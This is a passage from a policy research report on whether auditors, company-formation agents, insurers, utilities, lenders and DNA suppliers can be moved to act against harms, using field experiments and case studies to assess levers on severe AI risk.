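In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily must send the state regulator a yearly report from an outside auditor. Traditionally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose for false reports, and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Despite these rules, many auditors were probably skipping measurements, since factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that cost up to 40,000 rupees to do properly.

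Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories. The change had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
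3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other factories kept the old system. Engineers also made surprise visits to some of them near the end, and the results showed how dishonest the old system was. Auditors reported that 7% of readings for particles in boiler smoke were above the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59% were. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from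 attracting better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new system. This result is less certain than the one on honesty, because a few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of it. Capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves the effect, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. The drop was clearer for water pollution than for air pollution. The dirtiest factories improved most, but the share of readings within the limit barely rose.

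The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. It punished factories most harshly when they polluted far above the limit, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off utilities at nearly 10% of the factories. Owners therefore had reason to expect punishment if an honest report showed heavy pollution.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts together, so their experiment can't show which mattered most. Auditors reported much higher pollution levels when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay helped, but every auditor in the new system got it at once. The parts also support each other. A well-paid auditor whom nobody checks can still take a bribe, and checks do little if a reputation for leniency brings in more customers.

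The experiment strengthens Weil's objection to letting AI developers choose and pay their own verifiers. Gujarat's auditors were certified too, so a licence may not be enough to keep verifiers honest. A regulator could assign the verifiers, pay them from a levy on developers, and have a second team repeat a fifth of the tests. Repeating a test would be harder than taking another sample from a waste pipe, though, because the second team would need access to the same version of the model.

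### Asking for an anonymous company

A shell company exists mainly on paper, and criminals can use one to hide who owns money or goods. Under international rules from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a body governments set up to fight money laundering, the agents who form companies should therefore find out who the real owner is. This is much like the ownership check that a cloud company has to make.

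For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially, and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries. In the ordinary version, the sender claimed to be from a rich country with little corruption, such as Denmark. Other versions, assigned at random, mentioned the FATF rule, added the prospect of penalties, offered extra money for confidentiality, or came from a customer who seemed more suspicious. A separate American experiment included an email saying that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, enforced the rules.

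| Sample | Email | Offered a company without any ID | Asked for certified ID | Did not reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International | Ordinary | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| International | Mentions the FATF rule | 9.0% | 16.9% | 48.6% |
| International | Mentions the rule and penalties | 7.6% | 15.9% | 49.6% |
| International | Offers extra money | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |
| International | Suggests corruption | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
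| International | Suggests terrorist financing | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |
| United States | Ordinary | 11.1% | 0.4% | 72.6% |
| United States | Mentions the FATF rule | 9.8% | 0.4% | 76.0% |
| United States | Mentions the IRS | 7.6% | 0.4% | 79.9% |

Neither mentioning the rule nor the threat of FATF penalties made a clear difference to how many agents offered an anonymous company. Mentioning the IRS reduced such offers from 11.1% to 7.6%. The summary at the front of *Global Shell Games* leaves this out and says that reminders didn't work even with penalties. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014), a later account of the project, does report the IRS effect.

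But the IRS email made agents less likely to reply and didn't get them to check identity more often. Of the American agents who replied, 38% offered an anonymous company after the IRS email and 41% after the ordinary one. The threat seems to have made some agents avoid the customer without making the others more careful.

Offering extra money made agents less likely to ask for certified identification, but the share offering a company without requiring any identification also fell, from 8.7% to 6.0%, possibly by chance. Findley and colleagues therefore go a little too far in concluding that a significant proportion can be bribed to break the rules. Agents were also poor at noticing risk. A customer from a very corrupt country who worked in government procurement was as likely to get an anonymous company as an ordinary customer.

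A sentence in a stranger's email is a weak legal reminder, and it may look odd coming from someone who wants secrecy. A letter from a regulator might work better. Even so, Allred, Findley and colleagues, using data from 1,639 firms in 176 countries, found that agents in tax havens responded to mentions of international law in the emails. Overall, a customer would have had to approach about 25 agents in tax havens to get an anonymous company, compared with about 8 in rich countries. Several countries that license and inspect their agents had near-perfect records, which suggests that supervision helps, though it was not randomly assigned.

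In *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise in 2020–21, after a decade in which many governments had tightened their rules. This time 10% of emails led to an offer without identification, compared with 8.7% in the first round, and requests for certified identification fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The second round used a different pool of agents, so conduct may not have got worse, but there was no sign of improvement. During that decade Britain and other countries had set up public registers in which companies declare their owners without having to provide proof. The British register included an entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". A form on which data centres declare whether they train frontier models could fail in the same way if nobody checked the answers.

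### Brazilian mayors and reminder letters

The experiment with mayors tested the effect of information alone. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with Brazil's national association of municipalities at a 2016 convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors. They invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. An experienced local presenter explained the letters, gave results from randomised trials in several countries, and handed out a short written brief. About 38% of the invited mayors attended.

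Interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later and reached at least one official in 81% of them. In the comparison group, 32% of municipalities sent reminders. Attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 21 points. Most invited mayors didn't attend, so the invitation itself raised adoption by only about 4 points.

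The information also spread within town halls. Tax officials whose mayors had attended the session estimated the letters' effectiveness more accurately, although the officials had not attended themselves. This is mildly encouraging, because attention-based theories of the firm suggest that the effect of a single briefing will soon fade. The effect may have lasted here because a mayor could turn the information into a routine that no longer needed the mayor's attention.

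In a separate experiment by Hjort and colleagues, 764 municipal officials gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to learn the result of a study on early childhood programmes. They gave more weight to larger studies, but about a quarter didn't change their beliefs when they saw a result.

Reminder letters were easy to recommend because they were cheap, a third of municipalities already used them, and they helped raise money that mayors already wanted. The presenter could also cite several trials showing that they worked. Someone briefing an underwriter about loss of control would have no comparable trials, and the recommended questions might lose the underwriter a sale. Hjort and colleagues also can't rule out that a recommendation without any research behind it would have worked as well.

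### Emails to legislators about AI

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes the results of an experiment on American state legislators. In late 2021, two researchers and an AI think tank emailed about 7,300 legislators one of six messages at random. Every message included an invitation to a webinar. Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of a man after a facial recognition error, and some gave expert information. A comparison message only introduced the think tank.

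Stories raised engagement by 30% compared with the basic message, and expert information raised it by about as much. Engagement meant clicking on the material, registering for the webinar or attending it. Legislators in states that had not yet passed any AI law were more likely to respond, as were those in legislatures with more staff and resources.

This is evidence that a short message could attract officials' attention to AI, at least before ChatGPT made the subject familiar. The messages were about social harms, economics and competition with China, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether officials would pay attention to severe risk. Schiff and Schiff also didn't measure whether anyone voted differently.

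### Information, legal reminders and changed incentives

These experiments can't rank the three treatments by effect size, because each tested a different treatment on different people and measured a different outcome. They are more useful for working out what each treatment needs to succeed.

Information worked on mayors who lacked it, had the power to act and wanted the result. The effect was still visible after 15 to 24 months. Information would have done little in Gujarat, because auditors made money from unreliable audits and everyone already knew about the problem. Regulators, factories and auditors all told the researchers so beforehand.

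The legal reminders had the weakest results. They had no clear effect on most company-formation agents, and the IRS email mainly led agents not to reply. The experiment measured only the response to one enquiry, so it can't show whether a reminder would have a lasting effect.

Changed incentives had the largest and best-measured effect on honesty. The effect appeared in the first year of the new rules and continued through the second, and pollution was still lower six months after the last audits. But the new rules had ended by then, and nobody measured whether auditors went back to their old habits. The new incentives also came with checks and a regulator that punished offenders. If an insurer paid its underwriters a bonus for asking about severe risk, without similar checks and penalties, many might ask only as a formality.

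Most actors in the AI supply chain resemble Gujarat's auditors more than Brazil's mayors. Because policy limits cap an insurer's losses, an underwriter has little financial reason to study catastrophes, even after a good briefing. Reminding these actors of their legal duties is even less promising, since most have none concerning severe risk. The company-formation results also suggest that warnings could backfire, particularly with insurers. An underwriter who hears only that AI might cause a catastrophe may avoid the customer, as the American agents did at the mention of the IRS. Insurers would then add exclusions and refuse coverage more often, without asking any more questions about safety.

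### What must hold for the results to carry over

In the experiments on Gujarat's factories and Brazil's mayors, the remedy was known, researchers could observe the outcome, and the people they treated had discretion. Insurers, utilities and cloud compliance teams each meet these conditions only partly.

Insurers have the most discretion, though their remedy is less certain to work. An underwriter could ask for a developer's catastrophic-risk framework under SB 53 and results from outside tests. Researchers could easily observe whether the underwriter asked, but nobody knows how much asking would reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

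Utilities publish many of their terms, so changes in their conduct would be easy to see, but they have little discretion. State utility commissions have somewhat more discretion. A commission could ask large customers what their computers are for if it could connect the question to reliability or cost.

Cloud compliance teams have discretion over customers, but the most obvious remedy, reporting large training runs to the government, doesn't yet exist for domestic customers. The teams' decisions are also mostly private, but researchers could observe them by posing as customers, as Findley and colleagues did, and asking cloud resellers for large numbers of chips through a company with a concealed Chinese parent. The researchers would need legal advice and probably the cooperation of the Bureau of Industry and Security.

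Even a good result from a two-year trial would show only a change in conduct. Engineers could measure the pollution leaving a factory, but such a trial can't measure a change in the risk of a very rare catastrophe. Other evidence would be needed to show that asking more questions leads to fewer catastrophes.

### A trial with underwriters or utility commissions

Researchers have already run similar trials on officials. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) used field experiments to study how staff briefings affect legislators' positions. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues) tested a method of sending research to state legislators. The main difficulty in running such trials on people who could shape frontier AI risk is finding enough participants.

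For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone asks a safety question, this formula gives the approximate number of people needed in each group:

number per group = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the share who would ask without the briefing and *p*₂ the share who would ask with it. The factor 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold. If the briefing raised the share from 10% to 20%, the trial would need about 200 people in each group.

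The United States has only about 50 state utility commissions, so each group in the trial would have about 25. The trial could reliably detect the briefing's effect only if the briefing raised the share from 10% to at least about 42%. Changes in attitudes would also be hard to detect. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports experiments on making distant policy risks feel close, which were planned with 300 online participants per group to detect a shift of 0.23 standard deviations. With 25 per group, the smallest detectable shift would be about 0.8 standard deviations.

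A trial on commissions could still be worthwhile as a cheap pilot. Researchers could brief the staff of 25 commissions now and the other 25 two years later, then search public filings for any new question about frontier training. The people reading the filings shouldn't know which commissions were briefed first. If none of the first 25 asked anything new, that would be a reason to doubt that briefings work, but one or two new questions could easily be due to chance.

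Underwriters are a better choice for a full trial, if several insurers agree to take part. It could work like this:

1. The insurers enrol 400 underwriters who handle technology companies and tell them that a few applications over the next two years will be fictional.
2. A random half attend an hour's briefing on severe AI risk and receive a one-page list of questions to ask developers. The others get an equally long briefing on ordinary AI claims, such as defamation by chatbots.
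3. After 3 months, and again after 18, each underwriter receives two fictional applications from similar AI developers. One developer has had its model tested for dangerous abilities by outsiders and has a plan for containing it, while the other has neither.
4. The researchers record what the underwriter asks, and whether the careless developer gets a higher price, extra conditions or a refusal.

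A pair of applications would show whether underwriters can tell the careful developer from the careless one. If briefed underwriters refused both, the briefing would have made them more fearful but no better at judging risk. The researchers should therefore count refusals and AI exclusions as possible harms. Telling underwriters in advance that some applications are fictional might make them more careful than usual, but it would affect both groups and avoid the deception that Findley and colleagues had to use.

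The briefing should be part of compulsory training. If it were optional and only 38% attended, as in Brazil, doubling the share among attendees would raise the invited group's average from 10% to just under 14%. The trial would then need more than 1,100 underwriters per group. Colleagues may also share the list of questions, so it would be safer to assign whole offices to one briefing or the other, which might raise the total from 400 underwriters to about 600.

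With more underwriters, the researchers could add a group that gets both the briefing and new incentives. The incentives could follow the Gujarat design: a central fund would pay for the extra time a safety review takes, a second reviewer would check a random fifth of the files, and the most accurate underwriters would earn more. If this group did much better than the group that got only the briefing, safety advocates would have good reason to spend less on briefings and more on changing what insurers reward.

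## Experience in other fields: banks, lenders, coal insurers and DNA suppliers

In banking, project lending, coal insurance and DNA synthesis, governments or campaigners got companies to act against a harm that others might do with the companies' services. These cases are longer and larger tests than any trial with underwriters could be.

### Banks and money laundering

In banking, the pressure to act came from governments. The United States began making banks report large cash transactions in the 1970s, and in 1989 the leading industrial countries set up the FATF to write international standards. Banks must now identify their customers, watch their payments for unusual patterns and report suspicious ones to the authorities. The penalties for failing to do so are heavy. In 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay about $3 billion.

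Anti-money laundering rules recover very little of what criminals earn. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, estimated that the rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), Pol estimates that authorities intercept about $3 billion of $3 trillion a year, while the rules cost banks and other businesses more than $300 billion, or about $100 for every dollar recovered. Europol's 2016 estimate for Europe was higher, at 1.1% of criminal profits, according to interest.co.nz. Nobody knows precisely how much criminals earn, so the gap between the two estimates means little.

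Seizures may be the wrong measure, though. *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023), a post on the blog Moneyness, argues that the rules work by making crime more expensive, because criminals have to find costly ways around them. A drug dealer who pays a fifth of the takings to a professional launderer has less reason to deal drugs, even if the police never seize anything. This is plausible, but it needs evidence that crime falls as laundering gets more expensive, and criminals can also spend cash without laundering it. Judge and Kashyap used several methods to assess the American system in *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024). They say its effect is hard to measure, but call it complicated, expensive and apparently "far from effective".

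Money-laundering rules also harm lawful customers. Regulators may fine a bank for keeping a launderer, but a bank that drops an honest customer loses only that customer's fees, so banks sometimes close whole categories of account, which the industry calls de-risking. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the accounts of many money-transfer companies, including Dahabshiil, which Somali families abroad used to send money home. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2018 that about 80% of banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts between 2014 and 2016 over money-laundering risk. Some of those customers were surely criminals, but the estimate doesn't show how many. Ledger Insights' *Anti money laundering has less than 1% impact on crime* counts people shut out of banking among those the rules harm. A cloud company that faced similar penalties for one bad customer might turn away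 every start-up with an unfamiliar owner.

### Project lenders and the Equator Principles

Campaigners started the change in project lending. They targeted large banks over the damage done by projects such as dams and mines, and the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector lender, helped the banks respond, according to *Banking on Sustainability*. In June 2003 ten banks adopted the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for lending to large projects. A year later, the 25 banks that had signed held about 75% of the market for shared project loans.

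A signatory to the Equator Principles sorts projects by their environmental and social risk. For the riskier ones, it requires an assessment, consultation with the people affected and a way for them to complain. Full signatories must also have a sample of their deals independently reviewed at least every three years, according to the Equator Principles association.

Signing seems to have done banks little financial harm. *Banking on the equator* (2007) found that signatories were larger than other banks but similar in most other respects, and that shareholders did not react badly when a bank signed. Eisenbach, Schiereck and colleagues (2014) found that signatories' share prices rose on the news and that they gained market share. But *Environmental risk management and financial performance in the banking industry* found that signing was associated with less lending in poorer countries, though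 with more in developed ones.

The Principles also spread through banks' dealings with each other. *Self regulation in sustainable finance* (2019) examined 18,729 collaborations between project lenders from 2003 to 2014. Lenders under the most peer pressure from signatories were 33% more likely to sign than those under the least. This gives some hope that a few lenders could start a trend, but the study measured whether lenders signed, not how they behaved.

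The evidence on conduct is weaker. *Banking on Sustainability* reports that ABN AMRO, Barclays and Citigroup had built the Principles into their credit policies and staff training. But *The Equator Principles*, a study for a United Nations inquiry and a Canadian think tank, drew on interviews and signatories' own reports and concluded that the Principles did not change lenders significantly. The campaign group BankTrack looked for evidence of a consultation process and a complaints procedure in 37 projects, and in 24 of them it could not find one or both. The lack of a public document doesn't prove that nobody consulted the villagers, but it does mean that outsiders couldn't check whether anyone had.

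All these results concern banks and their paperwork. They don't measure whether signatories' projects polluted fewer rivers, though lenders that barely changed are unlikely to have made much difference. Banks can also leave, as four of the largest American banks did in 2024, including Citigroup, one of the founders.

### Insurers and coal

Insure Our Future, a coalition of campaign groups, has pressed insurers over fossil fuels since 2017, partly by publishing scorecards that rank them. Insure Our Future's *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2026) asks them to stop insuring and investing in new gas projects. The coalition's earlier campaign against coal got further. By 2022, 41 insurers had policies against coal, and they held 62% of the reinsurance market and 39% of the direct insurance market, according to Coal Action Network's *How global insurers compare on fossil fuels in 2022*.

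The best evidence comes from American coal mines, which by law must have liability insurance to operate. Carradori, von Meyerinck and Sautner (2026), in *Insurers' Underwriting Policies*, used freedom of information requests to get the insurance certificates of 698 mines in nine states, which produced 79% of US coal between 2014 and mid-2024. They compared insurers that adopted underwriting policies on coal with insurers that didn't.

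Insurers with a new policy cut the number of mines they covered by 16% and the amount of coal by 66%, relative to insurers without one. A failing mine might lose its insurance anyway, so Carradori and colleagues also compared how different insurers treated the same mine at the same time. They could do this because the typical mine had dealt with about four insurers over the period. In this comparison, a new policy still reduced the chance of an insurer covering a given mine by 12.7 percentage points, from an average of 41%.

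Other insurers replaced most of the lost cover, but about 36% of the withdrawn relationships had no replacement. Operators became 2.8 percentage points more likely to abandon mines that had depended on an insurer that adopted a policy, against an average of 11%. The effect was not concentrated in mines with poor safety records, so insurers probably weren't just dropping bad risks. This is unusually good evidence that private companies can close businesses by refusing them a service. It doesn't show that the world burned less coal, because other mines may have sold more.

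The certificates don't include prices, but Reuters reported in 2023 that insurance rates for thermal coal had risen by more than 20% in a year, compared with 7.3% for a general index. Brokers said finding cover could take months and dozens of enquiries. Mining companies responded by insuring themselves, and world coal production still rose. The South African company Thungela set aside 1.2 billion rand, and others put more money into captives (insurers they own), a workaround that OpenAI and Anthropic have also considered.

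Results are mixed for new power stations, which most of the policies were meant to stop. Insure Our Future obtained contracts from the Korean utility KEPCO and calculated that insurers had withdrawn 72% of the insurance capacity behind one Vietnamese coal plant within four years. Yet companies around the world completed 97 gigawatts of coal plants in 2025, the most in ten years, according to *New coal plants hit '10-year' global high in 2025* (Lempriere, 2026). China and India added 88 of those gigawatts. Elsewhere, the number of countries with new coal plants planned or under construction fell from 38 to 32 in a year. Insurers may have contributed to that decline, but solar and wind power had also become much cheaper, and nobody has separated the two effects.

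Western insurers could do little about plants in China, where domestic companies finance and insure them. The campaign has also had less success with gas, which fewer customers are ready to give up. Munich Re's 2026 restriction on new liquefied gas terminals applies to about 14 of the more than 100 under development.

### DNA suppliers

Laboratories order custom DNA from synthesis companies, and someone could misuse this service to make a dangerous virus. Companies that screen their orders compare each one with a list of dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA.

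The pressure came from governments, scientists and the industry itself. Leading suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed to screen orders, and the US health department published guidance the next year. The Institute for Progress's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* says the consortium came to include roughly 80% of the industry. That fits the expert estimate in ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) that 20% of orders still go unscreened.

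The share of companies that screen is probably lower, because a few large members can account for most sales. The world has roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), which sets a 2030 goal of more than 80% of companies screening. IFP blames the gap in screening on incentives. A supplier pays for checks that benefit everyone else, and competitors that don't screen can charge less.

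In IFP's model of how screening reduces risk, going from 10% to 20% of suppliers hardly helps, but the benefit rises quickly above 50–60%. At 70–80%, screening blocks many dangerous orders and deters others, because a would-be attacker risks a visit from the police. The model depends on guesses about how attackers behave, so the exact thresholds are very uncertain. The general conclusion that patchy coverage achieves little is more reliable.

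The checks are cheap. IFP cites a study in which AI-assisted checks cost $1.18 per customer, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer, and were at least as accurate. A British analysis estimated that compulsory screening would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, but this figure depends on estimates of how likely a man-made pandemic is. Nobody is known to have made a biological weapon from synthetic DNA, so we can't use records of past attacks to tell whether screening has reduced them.

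US policy became much stricter on November 5, 2026, when the White House replaced a 2024 framework that had relied largely on suppliers' own word. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the new policy, which comes fully into force in October 2027:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers.
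- Suppliers must use screening tools that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- NIST will test suppliers and their tools.
- Violators can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

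Privately funded buyers are exempt, so a supplier that serves only them has no federal duty to screen. Two bills in Congress would close this gap. A Republican and a Democratic senator introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would have the Commerce Department write binding rules, and the House has a similar bill. Neither had become law when NTI wrote in mid-November. The European Union, Britain and New Zealand are working on their own requirements.

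Buyers' rules can change practices that the law behind them doesn't cover. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) expects US market access to spread screening abroad in this way. LEED spread similarly from city government buildings to private ones, but federal research grants account for a much larger share of the DNA synthesis market than city governments do of the building market.

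### Lenders to AI data centres

The Equator Principles suggest a possible role for the people who finance frontier AI. AI companies and cloud providers used to pay for data centres mostly from their own income, but they now borrow on a large scale. Reuters' *Five debt hotspots in the AI data centre boom* (2025) cites an estimate by the bank UBS that data-centre and project financing reached $125 billion in 2025 up to November, up from $15 billion in the same period of 2024. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle also issued more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, over three times their recent yearly average, according to Eufinger and Sakasai (2026).

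The rating agency Moody's found that the same five companies had also signed $662 billion of leases that had not yet begun (Fortune, 2026). Accounting rules keep these leases off the companies' balance sheets for now. The leases equal 113% of the companies' adjusted debt, which implies adjusted debt of about $586 billion.

The Bank for International Settlements' *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* describes a common arrangement in which investors set up a separate company to own the data centre. That company borrows the money, and the cloud company rents the building under a long lease, often taking a minority stake and providing some guarantees. The lender's contract is therefore with the company that owns the building, and the developer training a model there may be a customer of the cloud company.

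Lenders closely examine whether they will be repaid. Their main tool is the covenant, a promise in the loan agreement that lets the lender demand repayment or renegotiate if the borrower breaks it. White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds* describes covenants on the borrower's finances and "cash-flow sweeps", which use spare income to repay the loan. In Creditflux's *Debt options proliferate as lenders back data centres*, a Canadian pension investor says it considers price, the relative value of different debt markets, the benefit of a lending partner and the quality of the tenant.

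Rating agencies ask similar questions. KBRA's *AI Credit* describes commitments that don't yet appear as debt as increasingly important. Moody's and S&P disagreed about whether to count a Louisiana data centre built for Meta as Meta's debt, according to IFR. S&P put no value on Meta's guarantee to the owner because it expected the building to be worth enough that Meta would never have to pay.

None of these considerations relates to severe risk. Loan agreements are mostly private, so a few may include terms that do, but a lender has little reason to add them because a catastrophe would matter to it mainly if the tenant stopped paying rent. The Equator Principles apply to every industry, so a bank that follows them may well have to review a data centre's effects on water and neighbours, but that review would cover the site and not the models.

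A lender could still go further by requiring the tenant to publish the catastrophic-risk framework that SB 53 mandates, and treating a serious violation as a breach of the loan. If only banks imposed this condition, borrowers could avoid it by using private credit, which costs about 1.5 to 2 percentage points more than bank construction loans, according to White & Case. On a $1 billion loan, that is an extra $15–20 million a year, which is enough to make a borrower accept some paperwork but not enough to make it delay a frontier model. Companies as rich as Alphabet could also issue ordinary bonds, which aren't tied to a particular building.

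### Who has approached these actors about severe risk

There is no published case of someone persuading a utility, a packaging firm, an underwriter or a lender to change a decision because of severe AI risk, though private briefings may have taken place.

Financial regulators have made the most visible approaches. In 2026 the European Central Bank wrote to the heads of the largest banks about cyber threats from AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026). PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* reports that it gave 110 banks until the end of October to produce a "comprehensive action plan". This is real engagement, since an attack that disabled the payment system would be a severe risk, but the regulator approached the banks as possible victims. Nobody asked them to consider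 what they finance, so a bank could fully comply by fixing its own software while lending to a careless developer.

In August, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bankers. FSB (2026) reports that he asked authorities to support the safe release of frontier models and asked financial companies to prepare for attacks. The first request comes closer to the source of the risk, but it went to governments, which already follow the subject.

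The Institute for Progress made the clearest attempt to get an inattentive actor to use its own power when it asked FERC for data centre security rules, so far without success. CSIS addressed its insurance proposals to Congress and other public authorities, not to insurers.

DNA screening has drawn support from the AI industry. An open letter published on June 3, 2026 called for compulsory screening and record keeping, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), and IFP names OpenAI's Sam Altman among those behind it. The White House policy followed five months later, but little of the credit belongs to the letter, because an earlier executive order had set a deadline that the policy missed by 15 months. The letter may have more effect on Congress. AI executives could easily sign it, since the duty would fall on another industry.

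### What the better cases share

DNA screening and the coal policies are better models than the Equator Principles or the money-laundering rules. The DNA screening standard is easy to check because NIST can send a supplier test orders and see which ones the supplier flags. A bank has to judge whether a payment is suspicious, and often no one can tell even afterwards whether it was, so the bank protects itself by filing more reports and closing more accounts. The Equator Principles' requirement to consult the people affected is also hard to verify from outside.

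How many suppliers a standard covers matters because customers switch suppliers. Coal mines that lost an insurer usually found another, and the mines in danger were those that couldn't. A standard that covers nearly every supplier leaves customers fewer alternatives and removes the advantage a supplier gains by ignoring it. Such coverage is easier to achieve in concentrated industries, such as DNA supply, which has about 200 suppliers.

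The law helped in two ways. Coal mines must have insurance, so an insurer could close one by refusing to cover it, even though no law told insurers to refuse. The DNA policy requires grant recipients to use certified suppliers and requires those suppliers to screen orders. Frontier developers have no comparable duty to hold insurance or borrow from a bank.

Even all three features together would not guarantee success. Banks have a legal duty and nearly complete coverage, but they lack a reliable way to recognise criminal money and still intercept very little of it. A cloud company can measure how much computing a customer rents about as objectively as a DNA supplier can compare two sequences, so a duty to report very large training runs could have all three features. A duty to refuse "dangerous" models would leave the cloud company, much like the banks, without a reliable way to recognise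 what it is supposed to stop.
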